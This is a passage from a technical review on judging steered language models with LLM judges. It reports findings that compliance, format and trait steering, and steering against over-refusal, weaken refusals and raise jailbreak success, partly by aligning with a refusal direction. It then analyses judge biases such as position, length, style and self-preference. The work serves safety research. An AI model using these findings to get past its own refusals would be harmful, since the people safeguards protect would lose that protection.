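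The researchers had also used the win rate to choose the steering strength. They tried several strengths on Llama-3-8B and settled on about 1.3, where its win rate on harmless questions matched the unsteered model's. They also wanted a low refusal rate, but at this stage they measured refusals on harmful questions, so the procedure favoured a strength that weakened the model's safety. This may have exaggerated the harm.

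That bias can't be the whole explanation, because a second kind of steering didn't have it. Xiong and colleagues steered the same models to write in JSON, a format for structured data, and chose the settings only by how well the models produced it. The success rate of direct harmful requests still rose to 11.5 percent for Llama-2-7B, 20 percent for Llama-3-8B and 15.5 percent for Gemma-7B. The researchers found that both kinds of steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens usually determine whether the model refuses or helps, so steering toward an opening brace or "Sure" can replace the apology that would have begun a refusal.

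The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. On a separate set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25 percent according to one refusal scorer and 86 percent according to another. Compliance steering lowered the first figure by 14 points and the second by 56.

### Stable exam scores and more successful attacks

General knowledge tests are no better at revealing the problem. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward nine traits such as sycophancy and openness, none of which was explicitly about refusing. They used JailbreakBench, which has both harmful and harmless requests, and sent the harmful ones alone and inside two simple templates meant to discourage refusal.

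On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With the templates, the change often exceeded 30 points for some traits. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50, so testing only plain requests would have missed most of the effect.

The researchers also gave the steered models two knowledge tests, MMLU and TriviaQA, and described the scores as virtually unchanged. That is fair for most models, whose MMLU scores moved by 3.2 points or less. But Llama 7B lost up to 8.5 points, and Qwen 7B's largest change was a gain of 12.3 points. On TriviaQA, all four Qwen models scored exactly the same under every steering condition in the table. Steering that changes refusals so much should change at least a few trivia answers, so it may not have been active during that test. The evidence that steering preserved knowledge is therefore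 weaker than the evidence that it changed safety.

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with other methods and models. Steering shifted reasoning scores by less than 2 percent on average, but it shifted social behaviours such as sycophancy by more than 10 percent in one model.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues trace the change in safety to geometry. Earlier research had found a refusal direction in the hidden state, which is the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests. Steering against this direction makes refusals less likely, whatever the steering is meant to do. In five of the six models, under one of the templates, the angle between a trait's direction and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in how strongly the traits affected attack success. To test whether the overlap was a cause,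 the researchers removed it. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the corrected steering direction is

v' = v − (v · r) r

Subtracting the part of v that points along r shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15 to 25 percent in those five models, so a single refusal direction accounts for at most part of the damage.

Steering that makes a model safer by this measure can also make it less helpful. Steering with one direction that pointed the same way as refusal lowered attack success but sharply raised the share of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused. A judge comparing the safety of answers to harmful requests alone would record this as a clear win.

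### Reducing over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé studied the opposite case, steering models so that they stop refusing harmless requests. They tested five steering methods on four models and separately checked whether each steered model answered more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, kept its general abilities, still refused plain harmful requests, and still refused them after a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to get around a model's refusals. For the last check, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts in all.

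The table shows the results for the difference-of-averages method. "Safe" is the paper's safety score, one minus the harm score from a model trained to detect harmful content. The researchers built this version of the direction with examples of refusals to harmful requests, so that it would preserve those refusals.

| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe after a jailbreak prompt |
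|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The last column of results shows a large loss in all four models, although the second column alone would make this look like a success for three of them. Llama 8B lost between 19 and 30 points after jailbreak prompts across the five methods. The paper's text describes this as a drop of 35 to 55 percent, relative to the starting score of 55. Changes in general ability were not statistically significant, except with one method that badly damaged Qwen 7B.

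Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak prompts work by making the model represent a harmful request as if it were harmless. When they plotted the hidden states, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay close to harmless ones. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer any request in that region would then also make it more likely to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt.

It is still unclear whether better steering data can solve this. Goyal and Daumé found that directions built with refusals to harmful requests were about as vulnerable to jailbreak prompts as directions built without them. Xiong and colleagues had more success with a similar mixture of 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts on Llama-3-8B. Their automated attack succeeded on 76 percent of harmful requests with this mixture, 93 percent with ordinary compliance steering, and 73 percent without steering. They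 call this result preliminary, and it covers one model. The high success rate without steering also left less room for steering to increase it.

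## Collecting the judge's verdicts

A judge may change its verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed procedure for showing the answers and turning the judge's replies into wins, ties and losses. A thorough version has six steps:

1. Hide which model wrote which answer. Label the answers A and B, and remove any text that would give the model away, such as a note about steering.
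2. Tell the judge what "better" means in this test and when to declare a tie.
3. Ask for a verdict with the steered model's answer first, then ask again in a separate call with the base model's answer first.
4. Read each verdict from a fixed place in the reply, such as a single letter at the end.
5. Combine the two verdicts under a tie rule, and settle on that rule before the test begins.
6. Save every reply, along with the order of the answers, the full prompt, the judge's exact version and its settings.

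*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cautious rule that counts a win only if the judge prefers a model's answer in both presentation orders, and a tie otherwise.

| Steered answer shown first | Base answer shown first | Recorded for the steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks steered | Judge picks steered | Win |
| Judge picks base | Judge picks base | Loss |
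| Judge picks steered | Judge picks base | Tie (first answer picked both times) |
| Judge picks base | Judge picks steered | Tie (second answer picked both times) |
| Judge picks either answer | Judge declares a tie | Tie |
| Judge declares a tie | Judge declares a tie | Tie |

This rule is still in use, for example in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the judge. It records a tie both when the judge finds two answers equal and when the judge contradicts itself, and the final totals don't separate the two cases. An evaluator who saved the raw verdicts can tell them apart, or apply a different tie rule later without paying for new calls.

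### Wording the question

Zheng and colleagues' default prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to explain its comparison before giving a verdict in a fixed format. Combining these criteria is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but in a steering test it's better to ask about the trait and the answer's usefulness in separate calls.

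Small changes in the wording of the judge's prompt can alter the verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges ten questions under two prompts that meant the same thing, with 20 calls for each combination. The majority verdict differed between the prompts for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those changes may be chance, since the majority on a close question can shift even when the prompt stays the same. Still, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, are right to treat prompt format and model settings as part of what an evaluation measures. Two steering methods are hard to compare if they were judged under different prompts.

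Telling a judge what to ignore can also make it ignore too much. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer also displayed citations. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations 85.8 percent of the time on one set of questions. The preference disappeared when stricter prompts told the judges to disregard citations.

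The researchers then used pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Under some of the stricter prompts, the judges declared ties on these pairs instead of choosing the complete answer. They still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93 percent of the time, so a check that used only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem. In a steering test, telling the judge to ignore tone could similarly hide a real difference in how well the two models explain something.

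The evidence conflicts on whether the judge should reason before it decides. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judging without written reasoning reduced extreme disagreements between the two orders, although it sometimes increased the average disagreement. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that a prompt with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring rubric made Claude Sonnet 4 much more consistent. Under the both-orders rule, its tie rate fell from 32.8 percent with a minimal prompt to 12.5 percent with the longer one. Because the longer prompt added reasoning and a rubric together, the rubric may account for much of the improvement.

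### Position bias from 2023 to 2026

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unreadable reply |
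|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt told the judges to avoid position bias, but this wasn't enough to prevent it. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer less often, in only 11.2 percent of cases, and the second in 28.7 percent. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent but made each call four times as expensive.

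The test was deliberately hard, and even people would struggle to choose between some of the answers. Steering tests often resemble it because a gently steered model and its base model usually write similar answers, which gives a judge little basis for choosing between them besides position.

Newer judges vary enormously. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first answer was from one half:

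position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.002, so neither showed much overall preference for a position. At the other end, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o scored 0.045, GPT-4.1 0.053 and GPT-5.4 0.083. Opposite errors cancel in this measure, so a judge that wrongly picked the first answer on 20 percent of prompts and the second on another 20 percent would score zero.

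The direction of the bias varies too. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as Soumik's, found that Claude 3 models tended to prefer the later answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the same tendency in Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of text summaries. Among 908 order-dependent verdicts, the judge favoured whichever answer came second in both orderings in 794 cases, and whichever came first in one. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 in the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore check the judge on their own prompts, since a low score on someone else's doesn't guarantee a low score on theirs.

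Pairs of identical answers are too easy a test to settle whether judges have position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that judges always declared a tie between identical answers, even though the same judges had strong position bias when the answers were merely similar. Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible comes from a test with identical answers, in which the share of picks for the first answer minus the share for the second was 0.04 or less for all five judges.

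Position bias doesn't always change the overall result. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents in both orders, using one closely matched pair and one pair with a large gap in quality. The direction of the result on each of its five metrics stayed the same after the swap. This supports the finding about which agent was better, but a consistent direction isn't enough to measure the size of a steering effect.

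### How position bias changes the net difference

Suppose a judge with no position bias would give win, tie and loss rates of w, t and l, for a net difference of d = w − l. Suppose also that on a share p of prompts the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first, and that these prompts are otherwise typical of the whole set.

If the evaluator uses one random order for each prompt, the steered answer comes first about half the time. The position-driven verdicts then split evenly between wins and losses:

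wins = (1 − p)w + p/2

ties = (1 − p)t

losses = (1 − p)l + p/2

When we subtract losses from wins, the two p/2 terms cancel and leave (1 − p)d.

If the evaluator uses both orders, the judge picks the steered answer once and the base answer once on each position-driven prompt. The rule turns that disagreement into a tie:

wins = (1 − p)w

ties = (1 − p)t + p

losses = (1 − p)l

The expected net difference is again (1 − p)d. Both procedures stop position bias from favouring either model, but neither recovers the information lost on those prompts.

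A fixed order is much worse. If the steered answer always comes first, every position-driven verdict is a win, and the expected net difference is (1 − p)d + p. If it always comes second, the expected net difference is (1 − p)d − p. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this error, because it recurs in each new batch.

The table gives an example of this with p = 0.3 and a judge that would otherwise record 45 percent wins, 30 percent ties and 25 percent losses.

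| Procedure | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 45% | 30% | 25% | +20 |
| One random order per prompt | 46.5% | 21% | 32.5% | +14 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 31.5% | 51% | 17.5% | +14 |
| Steered answer always first | 61.5% | 21% | 17.5% | +44 |
| Steered answer always second | 31.5% | 21% | 47.5% | −16 |

With a fixed order, steering that had no effect would still appear to help or harm by 30 points, depending on which order the evaluator chose. Some recent studies still use a fixed order, usually to save money. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in different languages and averaged both orders for most of its judges, but ran GPT-5.1 in only one order because of a limited budget. GPT-5.1's results may therefore include a position effect that the other judges' results do not.

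The scores from Norman and colleagues roughly show how much this matters with real judges. If a judge never declares a tie and all its position-driven picks favor the same position, p is twice the published score. The next table applies these assumptions to a true difference of +20 points.

| Judge | Position bias score | Balanced order | Steered answer always in the favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
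| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | +19.8 | +20.6 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | +18.5 | +25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | +16.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +15.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | +12.3 | +50.7 |

Herbster and colleagues used GPT-oss 120B to judge which of two steered answers was better. If the judge behaved the same way on their prompts, balanced ordering would have kept the loss to less than a tenth of the true difference.

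Dividing the observed difference by 1 − p recovers the true one only if the position-driven prompts are typical of the rest, which they often won't be. In the earlier example, dividing +14 by 0.7 does give +20. But a judge is probably more likely to fall back on position when two answers are nearly equal. If the answers to all the position-driven prompts were equal, position bias would not have shrunk the difference, and dividing by 0.7 would exaggerate it. It is safer to report the uncorrected difference alongside the share of verdicts that flipped.

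### One order or two

Using both orders costs twice as many judge calls but gives a steadier result. To see how much steadier, score each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The variance of one prompt's score, which measures how widely the scores spread and later determines the standard error, is

variance = w + l − d²

using the observed rates. In the example with p = 0.3, this is 0.77 for one random order and 0.47 for both orders.

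Whether to judge each pair of answers in one order or both depends on whether prompts or judge calls are scarcer. With a fixed set of 200 prompts, using both orders reduces the variance of the average by about 39 percent. With a fixed budget of 400 judge calls, judging 400 prompts once each gives a lower variance (0.77/400, or 0.0019) than judging 200 prompts in both orders (0.47/200, or 0.0024). The larger prompt set also covers more kinds of request, but the evaluator has to generate twice as many answers. With a single order, it's best to put the steered answer first on exactly half the prompts, since a purely random assignment can come out uneven.

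Using both orders also shows how often the judge contradicts itself, which a single random order can't show. The resulting tie rates can be high. In *WARP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, one of five judges comparing generated texts, had a tie rate of 46 percent. *WARP* treats higher tie rates as a sign of stronger position bias, but a tie rate alone can't show that, because some pairs may really be equal.

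Turning disagreements into ties lowers a judge's accuracy when one answer is clearly better. Soumik tested the rule on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, and the judges' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points compared with a single call. A tie always counts as wrong on that benchmark, whereas a judge picking by position in a single call is right about half the time by luck. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the rule distorts a net difference, in which lucky wins and unlucky losses cancel out.

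Evaluators may eventually be able to run the second order only when it is likely to change the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on four judges' internal activations during the first call. The classifiers were better than a baseline without activations at predicting whether the verdict would change after a swap. This method requires access to the judge's activations, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer.

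### Majority votes, graded verdicts and forced choice

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces random variation, but the evaluator still has to balance the order of the two answers. If the steered answer comes first in all three of three calls, a judge that favours the first position will probably pick it every time. An odd number of calls can't be split equally between the two orders, so four calls, two in each order, may be a better design, even though they can end in a draw. The effect on the tie rate depends on how the evaluator records draws and how often the judge declares a tie.

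With graded verdicts, the judge rates one answer as much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse than the other. This takes no more judge calls than ordinary verdicts, but the evaluator has to decide how to convert the grades into wins and losses. Suppose that on 100 prompts the judge rates the steered answer much better on 5, slightly better on 30, about the same on 40, slightly worse on 15 and much worse on 10. If slight preferences count, there are 35 wins and 25 losses, a net difference of +10 points. If they count as ties, there are 5 wins and 10 losses, the difference becomes −5 points, and the tie rate rises from 40 to 85 percent. Since the choice can reverse the conclusion, the evaluator should make it before seeing the verdicts and preferably publish the full set of grades.

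Under forced choice, the judge cannot declare a tie. The tie rate is therefore zero with one call per prompt, but judging each pair in both orders can produce ties again when the two verdicts disagree. If the judge splits nearly equal pairs evenly between the models, the expected net difference stays the same but its variance increases. In the example without position bias, 45 percent wins and 25 percent losses would become 60 and 40 percent, which would keep the difference at +20 points but raise the variance from 0.66 to 0.96.

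The greater danger is that the judge won't split those pairs evenly. It may choose the longer answer or the one more like its own writing, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct that. If the judge gave all the nearly equal pairs to the steered model because of its tone, the win-minus-loss difference would rise from +20 to +50 points.

Yagubyan found that judges often picked a winner between answers that they scored almost equally when grading them separately. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan attributes this to forced choice, but the judges could declare ties and sometimes did, so allowing ties may not be enough to stop a judge from picking a winner with little reason.

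### Consistency and correctness

Repeated calls show how stable a verdict is. Yagubyan made 50 calls for each of 29 questions with two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and calculated the flip rate as the share of calls that disagreed with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie)/N

Here N is the number of calls, and the other symbols count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie. If a judge picked A 43 times, picked B 5 times and declared a tie twice, the flip rate would be 1 − 43/50, or 14 percent. The average flip rate across both judges was 13.6 percent. Since Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between calls, that figure may include position effects as well as chance.

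A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6 percent of the time. The majority of three calls matched it only about 90 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent took 11 calls. If every question were equally uncertain, three independent calls between two options would have reached about 95 percent, but the disagreement was concentrated in about half the questions. The average flip rate was 23.6 percent in that half and 2.9 percent in the rest. Extra calls therefore add little on easy prompts, and an evaluator with a limited budget could save them for prompts on which the first few verdicts disagree.

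Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its word choice, reduced the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. These results cover only 29 questions and two older judges from one company, so they don't establish how many calls a current judge needs.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time the evaluator repeated the call in the same order. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves on repeated tests but had the two worst position bias scores of the 21 judges. Yagubyan's majority votes have the same limitation, because they converge on the answer the judge usually picks, whether or not it is better.

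To check whether the judge's verdicts are correct, the evaluator needs an outside standard, such as human verdicts on some of the same pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used a small set of human votes to estimate a judge's errors and correct its win rates. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, some judges' raw verdicts ranked models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the human one. For a steering test, the human sample should include steered answers.

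### Unreadable replies and changing judges

Sometimes a judge's reply contains no usable verdict, perhaps because it doesn't follow the required format or refuses to compare the answers. The evaluator can repeat the call with the same prompt and answer order, but should keep the failed reply and count the comparisons that still have no usable verdict.

Suppose a test of 200 prompts produces 80 wins, 60 losses, 50 ties and 10 unreadable replies. The net difference is +10.5 points if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable replies and +10 if they count as ties. It would be +5 if all ten were losses and +15 if all ten were wins. This range matters because the missing verdicts may not be a random sample. A judge might refuse to compare answers mainly when the steered model has given harmful help, and leaving those prompts out would hide the failures that the test was meant to find.

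The judge can also change during a project. Companies update their models, sometimes under the same name, and Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that later versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce their examples. If an evaluator tests one steering strength in March and another in June, a difference in their results could come from the judge. Using a dated version of the judge reduces this risk, but verdicts can still vary from call to call. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines this problem. If the provider withdraws the old version, the evaluator can send the saved answers from the earlier test to the new judge and compare both steering strengths using only its verdicts.

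## What judge models favour besides quality

A judge model may prefer an answer for its length, its style or its resemblance to the judge's own writing, even when the content is no better. Swapping the order of the answers can't correct for these preferences. Steering often changes length and style along with the intended trait.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose that a judge never declares a tie and reverses the correct verdict on a random share e of prompts. If the true win and loss rates are w and l, the judge records

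wins = (1 − e)w + el

losses = (1 − e)l + ew

The recorded net difference is then (1 − 2e)d. If the true rates are 65 percent wins and 35 percent losses, and e = 0.2, the judge records 59 percent wins and 41 percent losses, so the difference shrinks from +30 points to +18. Random errors make an effect look smaller, but on average they don't create one where none exists.

One-sided errors can create a lead between equally good models. Suppose the judge picks the steered answer in 10 percent of comparisons because of an irrelevant feature, such as a more confident tone, and decides the rest on quality. If the two models are equally good, they split the remaining 90 percent evenly, and the steered model finishes with 55 percent wins and 45 percent losses, an apparent lead of 10 points. The fixed-order formula for position bias, (1 − p)d + p, also applies here, where d is the win-minus-loss difference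 based on quality alone and p is the share of verdicts that the feature decides. With p = 0.1, a steered model that should lose by 10 points would appear to win by 1 point.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a judge may treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra words add nothing. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent against the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3 percent. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

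Soumik's *Judging the Judges* isolates length better. It uses 50 pairs of answers in which one expands the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A similar test compares plain prose with the same content in markdown, with formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
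|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges still favoured longer answers when the extra text was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 percent of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

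The kind of extra text also affects a judge's preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an elaborated answer to a terse one with equal content, but penalised obvious filler. Across 15 judges, they found that cheap models strongly preferred elaboration, while frontier models showed no such preference. Soumik's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is still a reason to check even a strong judge.

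Norman and colleagues found little sign of length bias on MT-Bench. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is hard to reconcile with the controlled tests, and the correlations are suspiciously small, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. The way the calculation combined the two answer orders may have cancelled a real relationship, so these figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

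### Style and confident tone

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for markdown isn't necessarily a bias. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent of the time, close to the human rate. The human sample is small, but the other four models were far above its average.

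Confident wording can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated preference for the added clauses was 1.78 on a log-odds scale, which means that between two equally accurate answers, it would choose the one with the added clauses about 86 percent of the time if their order had no effect. The clauses also made the answers longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of length.

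Newer judges can also respond to signs of authority. GPT-5.5, for example, favoured answers that displayed citations. Steering a model toward confidence could therefore help it win comparisons without making its answers more accurate.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text or text resembling it. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge their own and one another's answers to Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings and compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating from the other judges. The gap ranged from −38 percent for GPT-4o, which underrated itself, to +90 percent for GLM-4-Flash.

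Those percentages are hard to interpret because the other judges may be wrong and Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged but make all the percentage gaps smaller. The range shows that some judges rate their own answers higher than the other judges do and some rate them lower, but it doesn't show how many verdicts self-preference changes.

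A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they really are better. To separate the two explanations, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as a measure of quality. Their regression was

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ(own answer) + λ(same family) + η + error

Here S is the human score, β measures how closely the judge follows it, and δ adjusts for how strict or lenient the judge is overall. Each term in brackets equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and λ is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family. α is a constant, and η adjusts for the quality being scored. In the researchers' illustration, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

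The regression used to estimate self-preference was fitted to 5,364 answers from nine models, with three people scoring each answer on up to six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. The effects were small but comparable to a 0.02 difference between two leading models, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. The method assumes that people and judges otherwise share preferences. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, the regression could count that as self-preference.

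Later work suggests that self-preference is even smaller. A judge that can't solve a difficult question may pick its own wrong answer by chance, and earlier studies could count that as favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four of those studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. Half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

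*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above the others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, and 0.181 points including them.

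The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label produced scores 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than the "other" label, depending on the quality being scored, and true and false labels had almost the same effect. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. This strongly supports hiding which model wrote each answer. The experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar prose, because the models didn't write any.

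In a steering test, both answers come from versions of the same model, so a judge's preference for that model's family may partly cancel out. It won't cancel completely if steering makes the steered answer less like the judge's usual writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from another family may not be neutral.

### Predictable text

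Judges may favour their own writing simply because they find it predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token in a text. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if both had a probability of 0.25.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favoured answers with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written them. If this is right, self-preference could be a side effect of familiarity.

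Other evidence suggests that predictability only partly explains self-preference. When Zhou and colleagues compared answers across languages, the correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9 to 16 percent of the variation in a linear relationship. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge. The self-preference ratio for these answers was still 1.48 on coding questions and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Predictability could therefore explain nearly all of the effect on health questions, but clearly not on coding questions.

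*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's later training and the style of the responses also influence self-preference. It used three other language models as the standard of quality, so their biases could affect the estimates.

### How steering could trigger these preferences

These studies of judge bias used ordinary model output or specially constructed answers. Applying their findings to steered models is therefore an inference, even where researchers have shown that steering changes the feature that biases the judge.

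| Change in steered answers | Tested on steered models? | Possible effect on the verdict (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes: Vitenko's main edit shortened answers by 45.8 percent | Losses with a judge that favours length |
| Longer | Yes: reversing Vitenko's edit made many answers reach the length limit | Wins if the text looks informative, losses if it looks like filler |
| Different format | Yes: Xiong and colleagues steered models toward JSON | Wins or losses for formatting alone |
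| More emphatic | Partly: the cheerful and loving examples show a change of tone, not a general rise in emphasis | Wins with a judge that rewards confidence |
| Repetitive | Yes: Braun and colleagues saw repetition at high strengths | Losses for poor writing, partly offset if the judge rewards predictable text |
| Less predictable | No direct measurement of the judge's perplexity | Losses with a judge that favours familiar text |

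The effects in the last two rows can oppose each other. Steering makes the model choose words that would otherwise have been less likely, which should usually raise perplexity under the base model. But once a text starts repeating a phrase, each further repetition becomes easier to predict, which lowers perplexity. An evaluator can check for both effects by measuring the perplexity of the two sets of answers before asking for verdicts.

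### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. Their regression, with m for the steered model and b for the base model, is

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(L/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. Each θ is a model's general strength, γ is the instruction's difficulty, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently. L is the steered answer's length minus the base answer's length, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ measures how much length influences the judge. Because tanh levels off, going from 500 extra words to 1,000 matters less than going from none to 500.

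After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ]

Suppose θ_m − θ_b = 0.2, φ = 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. On a prompt where the steered answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46. The predicted chance of a win is 66 percent with the length term and 55 percent without it. If every prompt gave these probabilities, removing the length term would lower the net difference from about +32 to +10 points.

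On AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9 percent with concise answers to 64.3 percent with detailed ones, and this correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The correction works poorly if steering lengthens every answer by a similar amount. Suppose the steered answers average 200 words more than the base answers, with a standard deviation of 40. Then tanh(L/s) is almost 1 for most prompts, so the length term is nearly constant and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the steered model's general strength.

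Xu and colleagues prove a stricter version of this problem for models that give every answer its own quality score, θ. If x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias toward elaboration, then for any number δ

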